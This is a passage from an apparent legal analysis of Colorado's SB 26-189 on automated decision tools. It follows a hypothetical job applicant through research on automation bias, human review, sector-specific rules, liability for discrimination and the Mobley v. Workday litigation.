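Experiments on automated advice give some reason to doubt that human reviewers will correct biased recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 occupations with recommendations from simulated AI systems. The researchers made some systems favor applicants of a particular race and controlled the quality of the résumés. Participants with no recommendations or unbiased ones chose applicants of different races at equal rates, but those whose system favored one group also favored that group up to 90% of the time.

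The main candidates were similarly qualified, so participants could follow the biased advice without choosing a worse applicant. The result is evidence that people adopt a tool's bias, but weaker evidence that they would accept an obviously bad recommendation.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested how 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms when given suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. This supports the draft's requirement of subject knowledge, although even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

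Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received advice without the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether training reduced the effect of the errors.

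Better evidence supports making people think before they rely on the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One design asked them to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. As a group, the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, though participants liked the most effective designs least.

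However, a reviewer who decides first may reject more of the tool's good advice as well as catch more of its errors. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional judgment were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. For Solis, catching errors matters more, because the employer has already acted on the tool's advice once.

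The Denver employer could use this method by giving the reviewer the résumé and job description first, and the score of 61 only after the reviewer had written down a view. This is compatible with the statute, which requires access to information about the output but does not set the order in which the reviewer reads the materials.

None of these experiments reproduces a Colorado review, in which someone examines an earlier decision after the affected person has objected. The objection could help, because Solis can show the reviewer which line of her résumé the program misjudged. But the reviewer knows that a colleague has already rejected her, and may be reluctant to reconsider the decision.

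Even an excellent reviewer can only help people who ask for a review. Suppose the tool wrongly rejected two of the 77 applicants and 15 request a review. If those 15 were a random sample, there would be a 65% chance that neither of the two was among them. Wrongly rejected applicants would be more likely to ask if a specific explanation helped them recognize the mistake, so vague disclosures would also make the right to review less effective.

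### When someone else has the job

Suppose the employer sends its disclosure on 7 April 2027 and Solis requests both her data and a review that day. Under the August draft, the employer has until 17 April to confirm the review request and until 22 May to complete the review. It also has until 22 May to send her data, so the reviewer could reject her again before she learns that the program recorded only two years of experience. She should therefore send evidence of her work as a fleet coordinator with her review request.

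Along with that evidence, the reviewer should read Solis's résumé, the job description, the report of the main factors in her score and the vendor's list of limitations. There were only ten interview places, so the reviewer should also read the file of the applicant who took the last one with a score of 78. Solis's corrected score would be only one point higher, well within the variation that rewording can cause, so comparing the two files is a better way to choose between them.

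By 22 May, 75 days after the rejection, the employer has probably hired someone. The statute does not require it to dismiss that person or create a second job. The employer could still interview Solis for the next vacancy, consider her for a similar position, or invite her immediately if the new dispatcher leaves. Promising to keep her details on file would have no effect unless someone later acted on the promise.

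An employer might refuse the review by arguing that a review could no longer change the outcome. The August draft gives this argument some support because it defines a meaningful review as one that could change the adverse outcome. If the argument succeeded, employers could avoid reviews by waiting the full 30 days to send the disclosure and filling the job in the meantime. The draft's instruction to suspend an adverse outcome "where possible" would help little here because Solis cannot request a suspension before she knows about her rights.

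Sending the disclosure early would avoid most of this problem. If the Denver employer wrote to the 77 applicants on 9 March, the day after it settled the list, and held interviews two weeks later, a two-hour review could still get Solis an interview. Neither the statute nor the August draft sets a deadline for requesting review, so the employer could not refuse later requests just because they were late. But it could tell applicants that if they requested review by 16 March, it would do the review before interviews began.

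### California's human appeal

According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business in California can offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out. A business that chooses the appeal has no general exception for appeals that are not commercially reasonable. In Colorado, cost can limit the human review, but the employer cannot replace the review with an opt-out.

The two rights also apply to different decisions. California's right has a higher threshold for coverage, so an appeal there is normally the first time a human really judges the case. Colorado's right also covers decisions in which a recruiter read the file but an automated score still materially influenced the result. In those cases, the applicant can get a second human opinion.

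Solis might get no appeal in California, because the Denver employer could be too small to be covered by the state's rules or could rely on the hiring exception. But the exception requires a tool that works, and the employer would have a harder time proving that about a program that does not recognize four years of dispatching because of a job title.

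## Special rules for lenders, insurers, health care and schools

SB 26-189's hiring rules are the same for every industry. A bank, hospital or insurer that used the Denver scoring tool to choose a dispatcher would owe Renata Solis the same explanation as a trucking company would. In their main business, however, lenders and schools can use notices and procedures they already have, while most insurers and health-care providers have almost none of the law's duties.

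### The notices lenders already send

Suppose Solis applies for an $18,000 car loan. The lender obtains her credit report, uses a program to score her application, and refuses the loan on 5 March 2027. Two federal laws already require the lender to write to her.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. Under its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must notify Solis of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The notice must either give the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that it applied its "internal standards or policies". Colorado's August draft probably took its ban on that phrase from Regulation B.

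The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates credit reports and the businesses that use them. If the lender relied on Solis's report, it must name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score the lender used and the main factors behind that score, and explain her rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. A lender that approves a loan on materially worse terms because of a credit report must generally give the borrower a "risk-based pricing notice" instead. It does not have to give that notice if it gives every applicant a credit-score disclosure.

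Neither federal law requires the lender to mention its own program or to have a person review the refusal.

### Federal guidance on algorithmic denials

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. In 2022 it told lenders that using a complex model does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that they cannot choose the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form if it was not the real one.

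The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should confirm that both circulars are still in effect before relying on them. Even if the circulars were withdrawn, Regulation B would still require specific reasons, with no exception for algorithms.

### When one notice is enough

Under section 6-1-1704(6), a lender's federal notice counts as its Colorado notice if it "also satisfies" Colorado's requirements. Read strictly, this gives lenders very little, because a notice that met every Colorado requirement would comply anyway. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026) asked the Attorney General to specify what a federal notice must contain.

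In paragraph (d), the statute allows the federal notice to include a brief statement that a covered ADMT materially influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information and using the state rights. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) interprets the statute as allowing a single notice if the lender includes the required information about the tool.

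Rule 6.7 of the August draft is more generous to lenders. A lender complies if it sends the federal notice within 30 days of the decision and adds instructions for requesting details about the tool and for using the rights to data, correction and human review. It does not have to describe the tool's role or meet the draft's related requirements on inferences, scores and automatic-denial factors. A borrower could therefore learn less from her first letter than a rejected job applicant would. If the lender chose the ECOA option of giving reasons only on request, the letter might not explain the refusal.

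That leniency is legally risky. The statute requires the federal notice to satisfy "this section", which includes the description of the tool's role. The legislature authorized guidance on how state and federal notices interact, but a court might not let guidance remove a statutory element. A lender can avoid the problem by adding a paragraph like this one:

> A computer program scored your application, and we relied on its score when we refused the loan. You can ask for the program's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. You can also request your data, have factual errors corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a trained person who can change the decision. You can do any of these through the "My loan decision" link or by calling 719-555-0168.

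Section 6-1-1704(6) applies only to creditors, but draft Rule 6.7 also helps employers and landlords that must send FCRA notices. If the Denver employer had used background reports, it could have added the Colorado information to its 77 federal notices.

Lenders should check the adopted version of this rule, which is probably now Rule 7.7 because of the October renumbering. Under any version, the lender must still give the pre-use notice, because a notice sent after the refusal cannot serve as one.

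AFSA objected in September that lenders who add Colorado text to Regulation B's model form could lose its safe harbor, the assurance that a lender using the form complies with federal law. It asked for permission to send the unmodified form with a separate Colorado page. The statute seems to allow this already, because it exempts lenders from sending a second notice but does not forbid one, and it does not require them to deliver any notice in a way that federal law prohibits. A state form for the Colorado page, which AFSA also requested, would help small lenders.

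### Refusals without a federal notice

One notice is enough only if federal law requires a notice. Colorado defines an adverse outcome more broadly than federal law defines an adverse action.

If the lender offers Solis $12,000 instead of $18,000 and she accepts, Regulation B does not treat the smaller loan as an adverse action. Colorado's law might, because the offer is materially less than she applied for, and AFSA found no exception in the law for accepted counteroffers. If she doesn't accept, the lender has 90 days from the counteroffer to send the federal notice, which is 3 June for an offer made on 5 March. Colorado's deadline would be 4 April if the offer itself was the adverse decision.

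Another mismatch arises when a car dealer sends one application to several lenders. If three refuse Solis and she accepts a loan from a fourth, Regulation B excuses the three from notifying her. SB 26-189 has no such exception, so each of the three may still owe her a Colorado disclosure.

AFSA argued that dealers, not the lenders they work with, should be responsible for disclosures about credit access and pricing. That makes sense for the pre-use notice, because the dealer is the only business Solis meets, but less sense for the explanation of a refusal, because the dealer may not know why a lender's program scored her poorly. The dealer could still deliver an explanation written by the lender. Regulation B already allows this for federal notices.

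Federal law lets a lender respond to an incomplete application with either an adverse action notice or a "notice of incompleteness", which tells the applicant what is missing and how long she has to supply it. But Rule 6.7 of the August draft mentions only adverse action and risk-based pricing notices. AFSA reasonably asked the Department of Law to confirm that either response is acceptable, since a notice of incompleteness gives the applicant much of the information the draft was meant to give her.

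Regulation B generally does not require a notice when a lender acts on an account because the customer is behind on payments. A bank that uses a model to send an overdue debt to collections therefore has no federal notice to add the Colorado text to, and under the August draft it would have to write a separate disclosure.

### Human review of credit decisions

A lender that uses a combined notice must still meet its duties on access, correction and human review. SIFMA asked the Department to let businesses refuse human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card denials, if their disclosures clearly state the criteria behind the denial. But clear criteria do not help a borrower whose file is wrong. If a program records Solis's income as $3,800 a year instead of $38,000, the lender can refuse her by mistake even if it has stated its income requirement clearly.

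AFSA argued that routine review of lending decisions would do little for borrowers, because reviewers who look at the same information as the model will predictably reach the same result. It also warned that human discretion is a well-known source of discrimination, whereas a lender can test a model for bias and apply it uniformly.

These arguments conflict, because reviewers can add much bias only if they often disagree with the model, and in that case review isn't pointless. The risk of bias is still a good reason to structure the review. A lender could give reviewers written criteria, require reasons for each override and check whether overrides favor particular groups. Correcting an income figure also involves much less discretion than deciding that an applicant seems trustworthy.

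### Insurers

Colorado has regulated insurers' algorithms since 2021 under section 10-3-1104.9. That law prohibits unfair discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and disability. The ban covers insurers' use of external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and social media activity, and of algorithms and predictive models that use such data.

The Insurance Commissioner implements the law through rules for particular types of insurance. Insurers must report which external data they use and how, maintain a risk-management framework and have an officer attest to it, and assess whether their models discriminate unfairly. These duties resemble the ones the legislature dropped for everyone else when it replaced the 2024 Act.

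Under section 6-1-1708, insurers and affiliates "subject to the requirements" of the insurance law "are in compliance with" SB 26-189 in the practice of insurance, whether or not they meet those requirements. An insurer that neglected its bias testing would answer to the Commissioner but would still count as complying with SB 26-189.

The insurance law that applies instead is meant to keep insurers from using biased models, but it does not give applicants a right to learn what a model did with their applications. If an insurer's program doubled Solis's car premium, she would have no right under SB 26-189 to an explanation, correction or human review, though she would still get an FCRA notice if the increase came from a credit report. The Colorado General Assembly allowed, but did not require, the Commissioner to adopt rules on consumer notices and disclosures, which could narrow this gap.

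An insurer outside the 2021 law must give the adverse-outcome disclosure "to the extent applicable". The statute does not specify whether the insurer must also give the pre-use notice and honor the rights to correction and review. The insurer must explain those rights in the disclosure, which suggests they still apply.

It can be hard to tell which insurers SB 26-189 covers. By late 2025, the state's governance regulation covered life insurance, private car insurance and health benefit plans. A home insurer could argue that the 2021 law applies to it anyway, while a customer could reply that an insurer is not subject to "requirements" the Commissioner has yet to write. In one example in the August draft, a home insurer must explain a denied claim, so the Colorado Department of Law evidently thought some home insurers could owe disclosures, but the example doesn't include a reason SB 26-189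 would apply to that insurer.

The exemption does not cover hiring because the 2021 law regulates how insurers treat customers, not job applicants. If the exemption covered hiring, an insurer that scored Solis for a claims-handling job would have no obligations to her under either law.

### Health care

SB 26-189 exempts "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from its main duties, except in employment decisions. Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, and providers that electronically conduct standard transactions such as insurance billing. SB 26-189 also exempts their "business associates", such as a company that handles patient data for a hospital, for the services they provide to a covered entity.

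The exemption is broad enough that if a health plan's program recommends refusing to pay for a scan, the patient has no right under SB 26-189 to an explanation of the program's role. Other laws require most health plans to give reasons for a denied claim and to offer an appeal, but they don't require plans to mention software in those reasons. HIPAA lets patients see their records and request amendments, which helps if the program relied on a wrong diagnosis.

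Some health care providers are not exempt from SB 26-189. A clinic that takes only cash and never bills electronically may not be a HIPAA covered entity, so it could owe every duty in the law. A provider that treats Coloradans by video from another state does not qualify for the exemption, which is limited to providers operating from a location in Colorado.

Exempt entities must still give patients a general notice that they use "advanced technologies", including covered ADMTs. They can include it in the paperwork that describes patient rights. The statute does not define "advanced technologies" or require the notice to identify particular tools or decisions, so one sentence in that paperwork might be enough.

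The duties are fuller when a program helps decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance, including the discounted care that Colorado hospitals must offer to low-income patients. Suppose Solis breaks her wrist and a hospital's program calculates that her income is too high for a discount. The hospital must provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the program's role;
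- the types of information it relied on, apart from trade secrets and other protected information;
- instructions for requesting correction of materially inaccurate data;
- instructions for requesting human review or reconsideration, "where applicable".

The list looks much like an ordinary adverse-outcome disclosure, but the hospital may provide it in an "advance general disclosure" instead of writing to Solis within 30 days of the refusal. A leaflet for all patients could state that a program considers income and household size, but Solis could not learn from it that the program had counted a one-off payment as monthly income. The words "where applicable" also make it unclear whether she has a right to human review or only to instructions for any review the hospital offers.

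A separate exclusion covers medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees, such as a program it has cleared for finding tumours on scans. The exclusion applies to the device, so manufacturers that are not HIPAA business associates also benefit. A hospital's program for assessing financial assistance is not a medical device, so this exclusion does not cover it.

### Schools

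FERPA, the federal student-records law, applies to schools and universities that receive federal education funds. It lets parents inspect their children's education records and ask the school to amend inaccurate ones. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or start college. If the school refuses to amend a record, it must offer a hearing.

SB 26-189 lets these schools give notices through their FERPA channels and handle requests through their existing record and appeal procedures. Under the August draft, using FERPA channels does not reduce what a notice must contain. In the draft's scholarship example, a school that uses them must still explain the decision and the principal reasons for it.

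Two sentences in the statute suggest a much weaker duty. A school that already has a notice process "to comply with FERPA" does not need a separate one, and a school that has a "correction or human review and reconsideration process" for that purpose does not need a separate review process. Every school that complies with FERPA has a correction process, so on a literal reading, no such school would have to offer human review.

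That reading conflicts with the paragraph before it, which requires a "reasonable mechanism" for requesting both correction and, where applicable, reconsideration. FERPA's hearing is a poor substitute because a student can use it to show that the school recorded her grade incorrectly, but not to argue that the grade or a scholarship decision was unfair. A school would be safer adding a scholarship or admissions appeal to its existing procedures.

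FERPA does not cover rejected applicants, because it gives rights only to people who attend or have attended the school. If Solis applies to a community college and software ranks her too low for admission, she has no FERPA right to see or correct her file there. The college cannot sensibly claim to have met its Colorado duties through a FERPA procedure that she cannot use. It could open that procedure to applicants or create a separate one for them.

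Schools not covered by FERPA have no substitute for the required disclosure. In another August example, a private high school rejects a child partly because of inferences about her future performance drawn from social media. The school must make the same disclosure as any other deployer, including an explanation of those inferences.

### Public agencies

Suppose Solis applies for food assistance while she is out of work, and software used by Pueblo County calculates that she is ineligible. The county is a deployer only if it is a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether a county is a "person" or whether it is "doing business".

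Colorado's statutes leave it unclear whether SB 26-189 covers government agencies. The general definition of "person" in state law includes them. But SB 26-189 is part of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which defines "person" as individuals, companies and other "legal or commercial" entities, without mentioning government. A county could also argue that it provides a public service and does not do business.

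The law's structure suggests that it covers the county. Public agencies make most decisions about eligibility for public benefits, so excluding them would leave few such decisions for the law to cover. The school provisions refer to a "district complaint or appeal process", which would make little sense if a public school district could not be a deployer. The August draft also requires a disclosure when a covered tool reduces someone's energy subsidy, although it does not identify who runs the program. Its examples by sector omit government services.

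If a court excluded agencies, the law would still cover a private contractor that used a tool to decide claims on an agency's behalf. A contractor that only supplied the software could be a developer, but a developer's duty is to give documents to deployers, and the agency, its only customer, would not be a deployer.

Solis would still have some protection in that case. Federal rules on food assistance and Medicaid require agencies to give written reasons for a refusal and to offer a hearing. For someone already receiving welfare, the Constitution can require a hearing before the benefits stop. These procedures are stronger than a review that depends on commercial reasonableness. But they do not guarantee that anyone will tell her a program made the calculation, which she may need to know to find the error.

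AFSA also questioned whether the Attorney General can enforce a consumer protection law against other public agencies. The Attorney General's office is the lawyer for most state agencies, which poses a practical difficulty as well.

### The sectors compared

The table covers each sector's dealings with the people it serves. It leaves out hiring, where the full duties apply.

| Sector | What remains | What other law can satisfy | What disappears |
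|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Pre-use notice, access to data, correction, human review, records | Adverse-outcome disclosure, if the federal notice includes the Colorado information | Nothing outright |
| Insurers subject to the 2021 law | Nothing in the practice of insurance | All duties | Individual explanation, correction and review under SB 26-189 |
| Other insurers | Adverse-outcome disclosure; other duties unclear | Nothing specific | Unclear |
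| HIPAA covered entities | General notice about advanced technologies | Nothing specific | Nearly all other duties |
| HIPAA covered entities deciding on financial assistance | General notice and four disclosures, which they may give in advance | Existing review and disclosure processes, if they contain the required information | Guaranteed individual explanation |
| FDA-regulated devices | Nothing | Nothing specific | All notice, documentation and review duties |
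| Schools under FERPA | Notice, explanation, correction, reconsideration where applicable, records | The channels and procedures, if they are open to the person affected | Separate processes |
| Public agencies | Probably all duties | Nothing specific | All duties, if an agency is not a "person doing business" |

### The lenders' complaint

In July AFSA dismissed most of the seven domains as narrow or largely exempt and concluded that "what's left is Financial Services". It said the sector has no exemptions, exceptions or reasonable remedies.

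This is an exaggeration. The same letter thanks the Attorney General for the provision on federal notices. The exclusions for fraud prevention, money laundering and sanctions are especially useful to banks. Landlords have no exemption of their own, and employers in every industry have to comply. AFSA says a firm can stop using automated tools to hire in Colorado, but that would be a large change for an employer with thousands of applicants.

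The comparison with insurers is more persuasive. Lenders and insurers both use models to price risk, and both already face discrimination law. A borrower who is refused credit has federal rights to specific reasons and to dispute her credit report. SB 26-189 adds to those rights but adds none for a customer who is refused insurance, who may have fewer rights to an explanation under other laws. If existing regulation justifies an exemption, lenders have at least as good a claim to one as insurers. But the difference in treatment could equally be a reason to require more of insurers, which the Commissioner now has the power to do.

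Lenders also get less relief in Colorado than in California, whose rules leave out much of the data that federal financial privacy and credit-reporting laws already regulate. SB 26-189 excuses only disclosures that would break the federal financial privacy law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) predicted that this broader coverage would help Colorado's rules drive AI policy more generally. At the October hearing, business groups still complained about potential conflicts with existing laws, among other issues, according to Law360.

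The burden depends mostly on human review. Suppose a lender refuses 40,000 Colorado applicants a year. Adding a paragraph or a page to letters it already sends should cost little once it has changed its systems. If 2% of those applicants ask for a review and each review takes 45 minutes, the lender needs 600 hours of staff time a year, about a third of a full-time job. If 10% ask, it needs 3,000 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs, which is still a modest expense for a lender of that size.

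The cost of compliance in loan servicing could exceed these figures. AFSA listed payment deferrals, hardship plans and repossession referrals among the decisions that the law might cover. Lenders may make many of these decisions for each loan, often with no existing federal notice to adapt. A borrower who loses her car because of a model's error about her payment history has a strong claim to an explanation, but a lender has less reason to write one each time a model changes the order in which its staff call late payers. The Attorney General could reduce the burden considerably by distinguishing between these two kinds of decision, while still requiring lenders to provide notice and review when they refuse a loan.

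## Liability for discrimination

SB 26-189 does not require anyone to prevent discrimination. If Renata Solis is 52 and suspects the Denver employer's scoring tool favors younger applicants, she must rely on older laws, mainly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act (CADA) and its federal counterparts. Section 6-1-1707 governs how the employer and its vendor share liability under the state laws when a covered ADMT materially influenced the decision.

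CADA lets her sue the employer, but SB 26-189 does not. She must first file a charge with the Colorado Civil Rights Division, which investigates complaints. Under Colorado Civil Rights Commission rules, she can request a notice of her right to sue if the charge is still pending after 180 days. Her deadline for filing the charge runs from the day she first hears of the rejection, so an employer's delay in telling her does not shorten the time she has to file.

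Under section 6-1-1707, an employer cannot defend itself by blaming the program or by proving that it sent every notice on time. The section may also apply to hospitals that are exempt from most of the law, since their exemption covers only sections 6-1-1701 to 6-1-1706. But those sections include the definitions of "developer" and "deployer", so a hospital could argue that section 6-1-1707 makes no sense without them.

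### Neutral practices with unequal effects

Employers are more likely to use a tool that scores applicants higher for something correlated with youth, such as recent training, than to tell one to reject older people. In discrimination law, disparate treatment means that an employer treats a person worse because of a protected trait, and disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately excludes one group without sufficient justification.

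Suppose 40 of the 87 Denver applicants are aged 40 or older. Two of them get interviews (5%), compared with eight of the 47 younger applicants (17%). If nobody intended the difference, Solis needs a disparate-impact claim, and it is uncertain whether CADA allows one.

The 2021 text of CADA in Justia's *Discriminatory or Unfair Employment Practices* bans refusing to hire a qualified person "because of" a protected trait. *Litigation of a CADA Case*, a chapter in a guide for Colorado lawyers, explains that an employee must show that unlawful intent was a determining factor. But the chapter cites a decision about disparate treatment, where intent is always at issue, so it does not rule out disparate impact claims.

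The Commission's rules support a broader reading. They direct the state's adjudicators to follow federal interpretations "whenever possible", and the main federal law on employment discrimination expressly covers disparate impact. One rule also prohibits seniority systems that create unreasonable obstacles for either sex, whatever the employer intended. These rules cannot override CADA, and Colorado's courts do not seem to have settled the question. The answer also depends on the trait and the domain.

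| Claim | Does Colorado law cover unequal effects? |
|---|---|
| Disability, in hiring | Yes, under an explicit rule |
| Race or sex, in hiring | Probably, by analogy with federal law |
| Age, in hiring | Uncertain, because federal courts disagree about job applicants |
| Housing | Probably, because the Commission treats state law as substantially equivalent to the federal Fair Housing Act |
| Schools | Unclear |

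The disability rule covers any test or selection criterion that "tends to screen out" disabled people. The employer must show either that the criterion is job-related or that no job-related alternative would exclude fewer of them, so an employer with a job-related test does not have to look for a fairer one. The rule could still cover a tool that deducts points for employment gaps, since some applicants have gaps because of medical treatment.

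For schools, Colorado's *House Bill 26-1141* defines discrimination as exclusion or different treatment based on a protected trait, or a hostile environment that the school knows about and fails to address. It mentions disparate impact only in the duties of the college officials who respond to complaints.

State law matters more now that federal agencies have withdrawn from this area. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not repeal the federal statutes, so individuals can still sue under them.

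### Whether the vendor can be liable

Under section 6-1-1707(1), a developer or deployer "may be held liable" in a state discrimination case. But the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act's ban on refusing to hire applies to employers, and a vendor that only supplies a hiring tool has not itself refused to hire anyone.

On a broad reading, subsection (1) itself makes the vendor liable to Solis. Another subsection supports this reading by referring to a developer's liability "under this section". On a narrow reading, the vendor is liable only if it has broken an existing law, for example by aiding the employer's discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill supports the narrow reading, because it describes developers and deployers as liable "if they violate" CADA. The statute also states twice that it creates no new private right of action, which supports the narrow reading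 too.

The narrow reading fits those statements better, but under it courts would rarely have fault to divide. Until a court decides, a vendor cannot safely assume that only its customers will face claims.

### Dividing $100,000

Suppose a court holds both firms liable and awards Solis $100,000. It assigns 60% of the fault to the employer, which ignored the vendor's instruction to check a sample of rejected files, and 40% to the vendor, which never compared scores by age. The statute requires courts to divide liability by "relative fault" but does not define fault, so another court could reasonably reverse the percentages.

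If each firm pays its own share, Solis receives $60,000 from the employer and $40,000 from the vendor. If the vendor is bankrupt, she loses the $40,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $100,000 from the employer, which would then have to try to recover $40,000 from the vendor.

The heading of section 6-1-1707 includes the words "no joint and several liability", but the text only avoids creating such liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". In ordinary injury cases, Colorado law generally limits each defendant's liability to its own share, with an exception for defendants who consciously conspire. It is less clear that this limit applies to discrimination claims.

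Law firms also disagree about what changed. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists joint and several liability as a feature of the 2024 Act, while Seyfarth says the Act did not address how to divide liability. Seyfarth's account is more plausible because only the Attorney General could enforce the Act, so there were no private damages to divide.

The employer cannot use section 6-1-1707 to assign part of the fault to Solis, for example because she used an unusual job title on her résumé. But if she sues only the employer, it may argue that 40% of the fault belongs to the absent vendor. She can reduce that risk by suing both firms, and the statute preserves the ordinary rules for adding parties.

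### Indemnity clauses and insurance

Software contracts often contain an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. The table shows how these clauses would have changed the result in Solis's case.

| Situation | Solis receives | Employer bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays its own share | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Each firm owes its own share, but the vendor is bankrupt | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
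| Joint and several liability, and the vendor is bankrupt | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| The employer indemnifies the vendor, if the clause were valid | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| The vendor indemnifies the employer, if the clause were valid | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

Section 6-1-1707(7) voids both clauses, so the loss stays divided 60 to 40. The ban prevents a large vendor from using its standard contract to pass the cost of a biased product to a small trucking company. It also prevents an employer from using a contract to make the vendor pay for the employer's own use of the tool.

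The ban on indemnification covers only liability for a firm's own acts or omissions in violation of Colorado's discrimination laws. If joint liability forced the employer to pay all $100,000, a clause requiring the vendor to repay its $40,000 share would still be valid. Shook, Hardy & Bacon describe the ban too broadly, as invalidating any clause that indemnifies a party for violations of the law.

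The ban does not mention federal discrimination law. If Solis won the same sum under a federal statute, the employer or the vendor might be able to enforce a clause that would be void for a state claim. The law she sues under could therefore determine which firm ultimately pays.

Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* advises businesses to check their vendor agreements for conflicts with the ban. A clause that covers "all claims of any kind" is risky because the statute makes "the provision" void, and a court might strike the whole clause instead of only the part about discrimination. A separate clause for state discrimination claims would reduce that risk.

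Both firms can still buy insurance. If their policies cover discrimination, the vendor's insurer could pay the vendor's $40,000 and the employer's insurer the other $60,000. A contract could also require the vendor to add the employer to its policy, with much the same result as an indemnity. The statute protects "any person" who obtains insurance but voids contract terms that have the "effect" of indemnifying, so separate policies are safer.

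### A use the vendor had excluded

The vendor's documents describe the tool as unsuitable for dismissals. Suppose the employer uses it anyway to rank its dispatchers and dismisses the five with the lowest scores. One of them proves age discrimination and wins $100,000.

Under section 6-1-1707(5), a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Using the vendor's tool for dismissals met none of these conditions, so the employer is liable for the full $100,000, even if the vendor's model caused the bias.

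The ban on indemnity clauses also has an exception for this situation if the vendor gave the employer the documents required by section 6-1-1702. If the vendor spent $30,000 defending itself and the contract required the employer to cover that cost, the employer would owe $130,000 in total. If the vendor had not supplied the documents, it would still have its defense against the dispatcher's claim, but it could not use the exception to enforce the clause.

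A written exclusion may not protect the vendor. If its salesperson had shown the employer how to rank staff for layoffs, the dispatcher could argue that the vendor marketed the tool for that use. A vendor that only learns of the misuse from its usage logs is in a better position, because knowledge of misuse is not on the statute's list. That vendor could still face a claim for aiding discrimination, since section 6-1-1707 preserves separate liability under state law.

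### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading case on vendor liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and received no offers, according to Byte Back. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

In July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims. The court accepted that Workday, though not the employer, could be the employers' "agent". The law firm Akin explains that Workday's customers had plausibly delegated their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates to its software. A Colorado court that reads section 6-1-1707(1) narrowly might use the same theory.

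In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, even though they had applied for different jobs at companies that may have used the software differently (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Workday also argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and two federal appeals courts had agreed with that reading, according to HR Dive. The judge ruled for the applicants, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

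The applicants then asked the court to approve class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the classes on 10 November, saying they could include millions of people, and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people. It also says that each customer decides whether to turn the features on. Finally, it says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak because people join a lawsuit like this after employers reject or ignore them, so their reports would likely be similar whether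 or not the software disadvantages older applicants. A useful comparison would need the rates at which older and younger applicants advanced.

The applicants may struggle to provide those rates. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyze age because the data they had obtained did not include it.

Colorado's disclosure duties would help with the first of these problems. Solis has a letter stating that the program scored her 61 and that nobody read her file, so she does not have to prove that software screened her. The letter does not help with the second problem, because SB 26-189 gives her no right to the other applicants' scores or ages. Colorado's division of fault could also make large class actions harder. If hundreds of employers had each configured a tool differently, a court might have to set a separate percentage of fault for each one.

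### The abandoned duty of care

The 2024 Act's duties would have made the Denver employer look for such a pattern, but they ended when the Act was repealed. The objection to dropping them is that people cannot prove bias they have no way to detect, and businesses no longer have to look for it.

The Denver figures show how hard it is for one applicant to prove bias. Even if the employer had chosen ten people at random, it would have had about an 8% chance of interviewing two or fewer of the 40 older applicants. If the same numbers appeared in four separate hiring rounds, the chance would be below one in a thousand. The employer could compare rounds this way if it knew the applicants' ages, and the vendor could do so across many customers, but Solis sees only one score.

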